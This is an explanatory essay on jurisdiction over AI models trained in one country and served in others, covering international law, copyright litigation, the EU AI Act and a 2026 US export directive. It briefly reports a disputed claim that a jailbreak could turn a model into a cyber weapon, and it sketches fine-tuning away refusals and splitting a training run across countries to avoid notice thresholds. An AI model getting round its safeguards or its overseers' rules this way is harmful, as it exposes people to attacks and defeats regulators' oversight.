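# Which country's law governs an AI model trained in one country and served in another

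## What it means for a country to govern a foreign AI model

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and conduct. It is hard to determine for AI models because the work that produces a single answer can take place in several countries. For example, an American company might train a model in California and run it on servers in Virginia and Ireland. A developer in France might connect an app for patients to the model, and a patient in Brazil might use the app to ask how much of a medicine to take.

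Training is the long computation that sets the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Serving happens after training, when a server with a copy of the weights computes an answer to each question it receives. The French developer never receives the weights. Its app sends the patient's question through an API, an interface for requests to a model on someone else's machines, and gets text back. The provider, the company that built the model and offers it under its own name, can therefore refuse a request or change the answer, which it could not do after handing out the weights.

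Older AI systems, made for a single task, rarely raised this problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that they typically stayed on infrastructure in one country, whereas a general-purpose model easily crosses borders, even though its training or use may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Serving a model also involves several parties whom a regulator might address. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer who trains the model, the deployer who runs it and the user who sends the questions, and notes that the main frontier rules still depend on the computing power used in training. In the example, that points to California, 9,000 kilometres from the patient.

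### Making rules, trying cases, compelling compliance

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. The usual English definitions come from the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, an influential 2018 summary of the law (examined in Ryngaert's *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, 2021). Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mostly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. Each power has its own rules, and those on enforcement are by far the strictest.

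Suppose Brazil passed a law requiring any model that gives medical advice to people in Brazil to pass certain tests first. Brazil would have a sound basis for the law, since people would receive the advice and suffer any injury there. A Brazilian court could hear a case under it if Brazilian procedure allows claims against an absent foreign company. But if the provider has no office, staff or money in Brazil, Brazil may be unable to enforce the judgment. Its inspectors also cannot enter a data centre in Virginia without American consent. Brazil would be limited to what it can do at home, such as taking action against app stores and network operators there.

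Ireland has the opposite problem. Its officers can reach the servers, but the provider can send the traffic to Virginia instead, so controlling the servers does not give Ireland control of the service. The US government may also have power over those servers, since it can give orders to American companies wherever their data centres are. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The figure is rough because public information was patchy and the dataset names no operator for about half the projects. Still, Richardson and colleagues are surely right that a government's claim to jurisdiction over a data centre does not by itself give it control.

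Even within one legal system, a rule can apply before a regulator can enforce it. The EU's duties for providers of the most capable models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks after that date, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

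### The grounds for making rules

Customary international law consists of rules that grow out of what states do in the belief that law requires it. Under these rules, a state may regulate something if it has a "genuine connection" to it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional connections. Four of them matter most for AI.

| Ground | What the state may regulate | Who could rely on it in the example |
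|---|---|---|
| Territory | People, property and conduct inside its borders | The United States (training, servers), Ireland (servers), France (the app developer's work), Brazil (the patient's use) |
| Nationality | Its own nationals and companies, wherever they act | The United States over the provider, France over the app developer |
| Effects | Conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside its borders | Brazil, if bad advice injures patients there |
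| Protection of the state | Conduct abroad by foreigners against its security or another fundamental interest | Nobody on these facts |

The protective ground is a poor fit for AI models, even though governments discuss the technology in terms of national security. Its classic cases are counterfeiting and espionage, in which a foreigner targets the state. It would cover someone in a third country who used the model to attack Brazil's power grid, but probably not the provider, which only sold access to the model.

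The two remaining grounds for jurisdiction are less useful for governing a foreign AI model. One lets a state punish harm to its nationals abroad. States widely accept it for terrorism, but it is unclear what else it covers. The other, universal jurisdiction, requires no connection to the state, but it covers only a short list of crimes, such as piracy, genocide and torture, and the list does not include unsafe software.

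How strong a connection must be is less clear than the table suggests. Ryngaert criticizes the Restatement for treating territory as sufficient even though some territorial links are very weak. His example is a dollar payment that merely clears through a bank account in the United States; he and a co-author have argued elsewhere that this should not bring the payment under American law. The same question could be asked about the Irish servers. If a question from Brazil passes through Dublin only because the servers in Virginia are busy, Ireland has a territorial link to the answer but little interest in it.

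### The Lotus case

The classic authority on how far a state may extend its jurisdiction is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus hit the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule allowing the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute as long as no rule forbade it.

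In 1927 the judges split evenly, and the court's president decided the case for Turkey with his casting vote. The court said that a state may not use its power on foreign soil unless some rule permits it, which is why the Brazilian inspectors have to stay out of Virginia. But it said that at home a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and its courts to things that happened abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions.

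The Permanent Court of International Justice also had a narrower reason for letting Turkey prosecute. The officer's negligence took effect on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory for this purpose. The negligence on one ship and the deaths on the other formed a single offence, and neither was an offence without the other, so both states could try the whole of it. A model failure can have the same structure, as when a careless decision in California leads to an overdose in Brazil. The analogy is limited because a collision between two ships involves two flag states, while the release of a model involves nearly every country at once, and the court in 1927 did not have to decide what happens when all of them prosecute.

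The broad principle that international law allows whatever it does not forbid had critics from the start. Loder argued in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* that a state's criminal law cannot bind foreigners on foreign territory, save for exceptions that states generally accept. States later reversed the result for ship collisions through treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, which reserve prosecutions to the state whose flag the accused's ship flies and to the accused's own state. Serdy (2026) says that nearly all international lawyers today disapprove of the judgment, but he defends it. In his view, the outcome rested on the narrow rule about effects on the other ship, which one can accept without accepting the broad principle. He points to a 2020 arbitration over two Indian fishermen whom Italian soldiers had shot from an Italian merchant ship. The tribunal found that India and Italy both had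 jurisdiction, much as Turkey and France had.

Serdy notes that modern textbooks start from the opposite presumption, that a state has jurisdiction at home and, beyond its borders, only in a limited number of listed situations. The choice of starting point makes little difference for a model that people in a country already use, because those users connect the model to the country. It matters more for a model that the provider keeps for its own staff in California. On the broad reading of Lotus, France may legislate about that model as it likes, provided it enforces the law only in France. On the modern approach, France must identify a connection, and it is unsettled whether the risk of a future accident counts as one.

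### Why several countries can be right at once

International law seldom gives a single answer to which country's law governs a model. Several states can have a valid ground for regulating the same conduct, and customary international law has no rule for ranking their claims, as Transnational Litigation Blog explains. In the example, the United States, Ireland, France and Brazil can each be within their rights to make rules that bear on the patient's question, even if those rules conflict.

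American lawyers once tried to rank states' competing claims to regulate. The 1987 Restatement of Foreign Relations Law held that international law bars a state from regulating where doing so would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 version dropped that claim because state practice did not support it, and kept reasonableness only as a way for American courts to interpret American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that no such customary rule exists, but argues that general principles of international law, such as non-intervention and proportionality, still impose some duty of restraint. Lawyers call this kind of restraint comity, and for now each state mostly decides for itself how much to exercise.

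Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, raises a more radical objection, that a valid ground is not sufficient. He argues that every people has a right to choose the laws that govern it within its territory, so a state breaks international law when it imposes rules on people abroad who have not freely accepted them. His examples include the EU's constraints on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. The objection does not apply to shared norms, such as those in widely accepted treaties. Criddle presents his view as a challenge to conventional wisdom, and governments do not legislate as if it were right. His argument seems strongest against a rule that changes how engineers work in California, and weaker against one about what a company may sell to people in Lyon, since the people of France also have a claim to govern themselves.

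In practice, the limits on a country's power to govern a foreign AI model tend to come from its own law. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is more explicit about its reach. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the EU.

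### Private disputes and public regulation

The expectation of a single answer probably comes from private law, where it is reasonable. If the patient takes too much of the medicine and sues, a court must decide separately whether it may hear the case and which country's law applies. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats this distinction as foundational and names an EU regulation for each question, Brussels I Recast for the choice of court and Rome I for the choice of law. A court in one country can apply the law of another. If the French developer's contract with the provider names California law, a French court may well decide a dispute over unpaid API fees under California law.

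Regulators apply their own jurisdiction's law. The AI Office enforces EU law and will not fine anyone for breaching a California statute. The provider and the French developer also cannot agree that the AI Act will not apply to them. The distinction between how far a statute reaches and which law takes priority is somewhat less clear for American state law. Transnational Litigation Blog notes that a court may first decide how far a state statute reaches and then ask whether another jurisdiction's law should take priority, but that courts do not take this second step for federal statutes.

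This difference can cause problems for proposals to build legal compliance into AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that a system determine the applicable jurisdiction for each decision. The candidates include where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. Picking one may work for a contract or an injury claim, but public rules accumulate, so the system in the example might have to satisfy four sets of them in the same answer.

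### Four kinds of safety duty

Whether a legal ground is good enough also depends on what the country wants to require, so later sections test each ground against four kinds of duty.

- An output duty limits what a model may produce for a user. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the AI Act a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.
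- A release duty sets out what a company must test or mitigate before it makes a model available. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, must evaluate them, which includes deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. The duty does not end at release.
- A development duty concerns how a company trains, secures and uses a model internally. The same article of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. In the example, that means the locks and networks around the weights in Virginia.
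- A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information or report it to a regulator. California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks; the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

A provider can confine some safeguards to one country much more easily than others. It can filter answers only for users in Brazil, for example, but protecting the model's weights from theft can't benefit Europe alone, because a thief who copies them in Virginia can run the model anywhere. Some laws involve both kinds of safeguard. For the ban on intimate images, the European Parliament and Council mention output filters, which a provider could apply only to European requests, but also cleaner training data and training the model to refuse, which would change the model for everyone.

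## The country where the model was trained

The simplest answer is that a model falls under the law of the place where the provider trained it. The argument is that a country's law applies to acts done on its territory, that training is the act that matters because it fixes the weights the model's later answers depend on, and that training happens in a definite place. On this view, if a provider trains a model in California, the law in force there governs it, even when the model answers a patient in Brazil.

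People draw two conclusions from this argument. The first is that California may regulate training in California, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that no other country may regulate it, which follows only if a country's law can apply solely to acts on its territory. International law has no such rule, since it also accepts other grounds for jurisdiction, such as nationality and effects. But a legislature can limit its own statute to acts on its territory, and copyright statutes generally have this limit. The argument is therefore strongest in copyright, where parties have also litigated it most.

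### How copyright law locates training

Developers copy huge amounts of text and images to train a model, and copyright owners can object. Poesen, in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, explains how an EU court would handle such a claim. The court first applies the copyright law of the country for which the owner claims protection, as Article 8(1) of the EU's Rome II Regulation requires. It then asks whether that law protects the owner against the copying in question. A country's copyright law protects only against infringements within its territory.

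Suppose a French photographer finds that a company copied her pictures onto a server in Virginia. If she claims under French law, the court will apply it and she will lose. She could claim under American law instead, but the company can then argue that the copying was "fair use", a broad American exception. Poesen adds that training can involve several acts of copying, and that a court should generally locate each one separately.

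### Getty Images v Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images tested the argument in the High Court in London when it sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copying its photographs to train the model. Getty needed to show that the copying took place in the United Kingdom, and by its own account the oral evidence at trial persuaded it to drop the training claims. The court's December 2025 order in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* dismissed them. The judge, Joanna Smith, did not want anyone to suggest later that the court had ruled on those claims, so she had the order record that Getty fought them "all the way to closing submissions" and then abandoned them.

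The case is thus weaker authority than its reputation suggests. *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (University of London, 2026) concludes that companies can train abroad and UK copyright law will not reach them. That is probably a good prediction, but Getty lost on this point for lack of evidence, and the court did not rule on it. Stability's base in London still did not help Getty, because what mattered was where the copying happened.

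Getty's second argument did not depend on any training in Britain. UK law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty claimed that making the weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright. Stability had offered the weights for download there, so Getty argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy.

In its main judgment of November 2025, the High Court accepted that something intangible, like a set of weights, can be an "article" under the statute. But it held that these weights were not an infringing copy, because the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works (quoted in Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*). The weights were numbers that Stability had derived from the pictures, and using infringing copies to make something does not make the result an infringing copy.

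The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the question before and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and the ruling stands unless that court reverses it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing.

Even a win for Getty might change little for frontier models, because its claim relied on weights that people in Britain could download. A provider that keeps the weights in Virginia and sends only answers to Britain has not imported the weights.

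Getty did succeed on part of its trade mark claim, which was about watermarks in generated images. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against that finding, saying the evidence supported her findings about activity in the UK. The place of training was no defence because the claim concerned what the model produced for people in Britain.

### Moving the training run

Countries disagree about whether training on copyrighted works is lawful. If each country's copyright law covers only copying done within its borders, a developer can train a model in a country that allows it and then offer the model in countries that would have forbidden the training. Rättzén (2025), in *Location Is All You Need*, calls this a loophole in the international copyright system.

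In the EU, a copyright owner can use a machine-readable notice to opt out of having commercial developers mine a work for data. American law has no such opt-out, only the fair use test. Poesen points out that a developer could therefore avoid the European opt-outs by training in the United States. He insists that the problem is more than hypothetical, but his evidence is the difference between the laws, and he cites no developer that moved. Most of the leading Western providers are already American, so they don't need to move.

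Poesen considers two other ways to choose the governing law, but neither closes the loophole. One would use the law of the country whose servers held the scraped work, but then owners could move their files to a country with strict copyright law. The other would use the law of the developer's residence, which a developer can change. He suggests that it may be better to look at where the infringement has its effects, or to let courts weigh several connections. Under either approach, the place of training would no longer settle which law applies.

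### The EU's answer

The EU tried to close the loophole through the AI Act. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs. Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that this duty applies wherever the model was trained. The stated purpose is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

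Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy extends EU copyright law to training abroad. Poesen names several scholars who conclude that a model sold in the EU must have followed EU copyright law during training, wherever that took place, because the duty would otherwise be pointless. Rättzén also reads the Act as extending EU rules to training abroad. Poesen is unconvinced, because a duty to have a policy is "just that" and does not change the territorial scope of copyright law. The recital supports the other scholars' reading, but recitals in EU law only help to interpret the articles and cannot create new duties.

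Poesen cites Quintais as sharing his view. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025), a policy brief written for a think tank with support from Meta and Google, Quintais explains part of the difficulty by stressing that the AI Act and copyright law work differently. The AI Act is public law, modelled on product safety rules, while copyright is private law, and owners enforce it themselves. The 27 member states have also implemented the EU's copyright directive somewhat differently, so a provider in California that wants to comply with "EU copyright law" faces more than one set of rules.

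These doubts seem stronger against some uses of Article 53 than against others. If the French photographer sued over the copies made in Virginia, she would struggle to find anything in the article that makes them an infringement of French copyright. But the European Commission could check whether the provider has a policy that respects opt-outs, and treat a missing policy as a breach of the conditions for selling in the EU, without proving an infringement. The regulated act would then be the sale, and the training abroad would matter only because the conditions of sale refer to it.

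In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, Shemtov (2026) argues that the UK should not copy this approach. He thinks it fits badly with public international law and the territorial character of copyright, and that the EU's version has uncertain legal foundations and may not work. He also expects that copying it would discourage investment in Britain and limit British access to advanced models.

The economic argument is more persuasive than the one about international law. A provider gives up less by skipping Britain than by skipping the whole EU, so Britain has less bargaining power. The international law argument is less convincing where a state only sets conditions for sales at home, since those sales give the state its own territorial connection. Doing nothing also puts British developers who train at home at a disadvantage, because they must follow stricter rules than foreign competitors who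 sell to the same customers.

Rättzén worries instead that other countries will imitate the EU's approach. A provider trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If each country applied its own copyright law to the same training run, the provider would have to satisfy all of those laws at once or make different models for different markets. He would prefer a treaty, and cites patents as a precedent. Under the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, the owner of a patented manufacturing process can stop others from importing products made directly by that process. States agreed on how far this right extends instead of each deciding alone. If there is no treaty, he suggests regulating what models produce instead of what goes into them.

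### OpenAI's objection in Canada and India

OpenAI has argued in several countries that it trains its models elsewhere. Courts have responded differently, partly because they were deciding different questions. In Canada, a group of news organisations including the Toronto Star and the CBC sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles to train ChatGPT. CP24 (2025) reported that OpenAI replied that it is not located in Ontario, does no business there, and crawled the web and trained its models outside the province. It wanted an American court to hear the case.

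In November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court refused to dismiss the news publishers' suit against OpenAI. The court found that it had jurisdiction over six of the OpenAI companies for claims of copyright infringement, unjust enrichment and breach of contract, according to Wolanski and Taillieu's *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*. *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal in November 2026.

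The publishers have not yet won on the question of training, however. Sookman (2025) notes that the Superior Court left open whether the copyright claims fall within the territorial scope of Canada's Copyright Act. The Ontario courts have settled what international law calls jurisdiction to adjudicate, but not how far Canada's rules reach.

Canada's Federal Court addressed that second question on 24 November 2026, eleven days after the Ontario appeal ruling. It struck out a class action by four authors against Meta because Meta had done the copying and training for its Llama models in the United States. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec. The ruling supports OpenAI's view of the Copyright Act, but the Ontario publishers also have contract and unjust enrichment claims, which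 need not depend on where the copying happened.

The Delhi High Court went further than the Ontario courts. In the Indian news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its content, the judge found that Indian copyright law applied to the training because OpenAI had accessed the content from India, according to *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover* (Faisal, 2026). But in July 2026 he refused an interim injunction and held that storing ANI's works did not infringe copyright, as reported in *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement* (Prasad, 2026). He considered OpenAI's use of the works protected by India's "fair dealing" exception for research.

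Both sides have challenged the ruling. ANI appealed against the refusal of the injunction, arguing that the judge confused India's fair dealing exception with America's broader fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). OpenAI, which had won, filed its own challenge on 21 November against the finding that Indian law applies. It says that accessing public content in India does not mean it trained anything there. ANI answers that training began when OpenAI took articles from its website in India, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI挑战印度版权管辖* (2026). The court scheduled OpenAI's challenge for 5 December 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026).

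OpenAI has good reason to challenge the finding that Indian law applies, even though it won the ruling. If ANI succeeds on fair dealing, that finding will be all that connects OpenAI's servers abroad to liability in India, and other Indian publishers could rely on it too. The finding would also be hard to confine to India, because developers collect training text from websites all over the world. If taking the text is enough, nearly every country could apply its copyright law to nearly every frontier model. A safety rule would be much harder to justify this way, because copying Indian news articles gives India an interest in those articles, but not obviously in how the developer guards its model's weights.

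### Training in several countries

The argument also assumes that training happens in one place. Poesen observes that the machines are often in more than one country, which creates problems for both copyright and safety law.

One common way to split a training run across sites is to give each site a copy of the model and different data, and have the sites exchange updates to keep their copies identical. A developer could process disputed books only at a site in a permissive country, and everything else at a site in a strict one. No copy of the books would be stored in the strict country, but the weights there would still come partly from training on them. Under the High Court's reasoning in Getty, having those weights would not infringe copyright unless they contained a copy of the books.

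A large training run can escape safety rules if each country counts only the part done on its own soil. Suppose several countries count this way and require notice of any run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that splits a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations equally between four of them performs 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in each and need not notify anyone. Each country could prevent this by counting the whole run whenever a substantial part of it takes place on its territory. The territorial ground of jurisdiction seems to allow this, much as it let Turkey try the whole offence in the Lotus case.

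Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, raises a similar problem. If a developer in Lyon downloads an American model and fine-tunes it to stop refusing dangerous requests, France can regulate the fine-tuning on the basis of territory, but not the original training. France's authority is less clear if the developer uploads the examples through an API and the provider runs the fine-tuning in Virginia. The developer still chose the examples in France and sent them from there, which might be enough under the Delhi court's reasoning. Providers also do a good deal of training after the first long run, including much of the work of teaching a model to refuse, and if they do it in another country, the model has no single country of training.

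### Which safety duties the place of training can support

Jurisdiction based on where a model was trained works best for duties that concern its development. The country can require the provider to secure the weights, control who may copy them, and disclose facts such as the size of the training run or a theft of the weights. It can enforce these duties because its inspectors can reach the buildings, the chips and some of the staff. But its control over the weights can end quickly because they are files. Once the provider has copied them to servers abroad, the inspectors can examine only the copies that remain in the country.

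The place of training is a weaker basis for release duties, because they regulate making the model available, which may happen in another country. The country of training can still require tests before the weights leave its territory. The place of training is the weakest basis for output duties, since the provider may compute the answer in one country for a user in another, long after training has ended. A receiving country like Brazil, where the provider has trained nothing, cannot base any of the four kinds of duty on the place of training.

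A provider that dislikes the rules can also move training to another country, but a frontier model needs a very large data centre there. Suppose a run needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> per second but achieves 40% of that in practice. To finish in 100 days, the provider needs about 290,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. The new host country must have that capacity free or let the provider build it, and the chips may need an American export licence. The available data centre may also belong to another American company.

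A country that already hosts frontier training can probably impose moderate duties on it without driving it away immediately, although a provider can choose a different country for its next data centre. Rules on fine-tuning are much easier to escape. A fine-tuning job that needs a thousandth of the computation of a 100-day frontier training run would take about 290 chips for the same period, and a developer could rent those in many countries.

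## The developer's home country

A provider can train its next model abroad more easily than it can move the whole company there. Its home country, where it is based and normally develops its models, keeps power over it wherever the data centres are. A court in the home country can order the directors to act and punish them if they refuse. Officials can freeze the company's money and question the engineers who built the model. The home government can usually control the weights too, and can tell the provider to delete copies it keeps on servers abroad, for example in Ireland.

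The home country also has about the strongest legal grounds possible for regulating the developer. The company is its national and does much of its work there, so the country doesn't have to base its claim on effects within its borders. A receiving country such as Brazil may have an equally valid claim to make rules, but the home country can enforce its own without outside help. It has much less power over a provider that publishes its weights, because no order to the company can bring back copies already downloaded abroad.

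Governments regulate models developed in their country for two different purposes. Export controls limit which foreigners may have a model, mainly to protect the home country from them. Safety duties set out what the provider must do about the model's dangers, which can protect anyone the model might harm. A government can strictly control who gets a model while doing very little about safety. In June 2026, for example, the US government cut off two frontier models worldwide while its safety review of such models was voluntary.

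### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, a more specialised related model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to a foreign person. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same foreign country.

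The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the country. The letter therefore covered a French student in Boston and a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic itself.

Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company would comply but disagreed with the order, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

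The concern was apparently a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Rozenshtein (2026) gives two accounts of it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government published no evidence that would settle the matter.

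Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the full requirement. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the scope of the requirements if circumstances changed.

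The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made several commitments, including one to detect and address security problems proactively. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Fable came back with tighter guardrails.

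The US government used its power over supply to obtain safety measures, although no statute set a safety standard. The models had been off for 18 days, so Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to agree. Users in Brazil and France also got the tighter guardrails, although their governments had no part in the agreement.

### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was an existing kind of order known as an "is-informed" letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The bureau normally publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also write privately to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain transaction. The letter takes effect at once, and the bureau does not have to consult the public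 first.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Those letters concerned particular customers who might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreigner in the world.

It rested on two legal bases:

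- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the bureau to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

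The regulation on military intelligence is an odd basis for a worldwide order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the order also excluded customers with no link to those services, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Perhaps the government thought that customers anywhere might pass access on, but that would support checking customers more than excluding all of them.

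The part of the letter about foreigners inside the United States relied on the concept of a "deemed export". If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. This makes sense for blueprints, because an engineer who studies them can take the knowledge home, but it is less clear that someone who chats with a model learns how to build one.

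### Whether API access is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any use of the running model. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers and hardly any of its users.

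A control on use has to overcome the Commerce Department's own earlier advice. The bureau had issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises:

- In 2009 it concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of the data that a customer creates with it and sends abroad.
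- In 2011 it concluded that such a company therefore needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it concluded that letting people use software in the cloud is not an export of the software if they do not download it.

The 2014 opinion covers the situation closest to using an API, because a person in Brazil who sends a question to a model in Virginia is using cloud software without downloading it. The cloud industry has relied on the opinions ever since, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website when the bureau sent the letter to Anthropic.

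The Harvard Law Review essay also argues from the text of the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access does not count as a release. The rules also leave out object code, the machine-readable form in which companies sell most programs. A skilled person can slowly reconstruct an imperfect version of the source code from object code, but the rules do not treat that possibility as a release.

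That comparison answers what is probably the Commerce Department's best argument, which concerns distillation. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The argument is that if access lets someone reproduce the technology, giving access amounts to handing the technology over. This seems too broad to justify banning everybody, because copying a model this way takes far more questions than ordinary customers ever send, and a provider can watch for it.

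Rozenshtein suggests that the government would do better to treat the model's answers as the exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a detailed answer about building an attack tool might qualify. Sending that answer to someone abroad would then be an export in the ordinary sense. The old opinions are also less of an obstacle to this approach, because the customer receives know-how from the model instead of supplying it, as a customer renting computing power does.

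But this theory supports a control on only certain answers. To justify a ban on all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, a point the two sides disputed. The letter also did not rely on this theory. It named the two models but did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items that those outputs might help someone build.

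The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clearer authority by adding remote access to the activities it can license. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, where the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress when the directive ended.

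Critics of the directive treat the bill as evidence that the Commerce Department lacked the power it claimed. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes spell out a power that already exists. Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors in the Senate, said that the bureau had no authority to require a licence when foreigners train AI models remotely on American chips. The bill covers remote access to items already subject to the export rules, so the bureau would still have to establish that a model is such an item. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule four months later.

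On balance, the Commerce Department's claim that access is an export looks weak under the law as it stood in June 2026. But the dispute was about what Congress had authorised, and Congress could fix most of the defects with a one-page amendment. International law clearly allowed the United States to regulate what an American company does with servers in Virginia.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

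Only one challenge to the directive is known to have reached a court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, asking the court to set the directive aside (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export statute. It also invoked a federal law that protects the free flow of "informational materials" across borders, even under sanctions.

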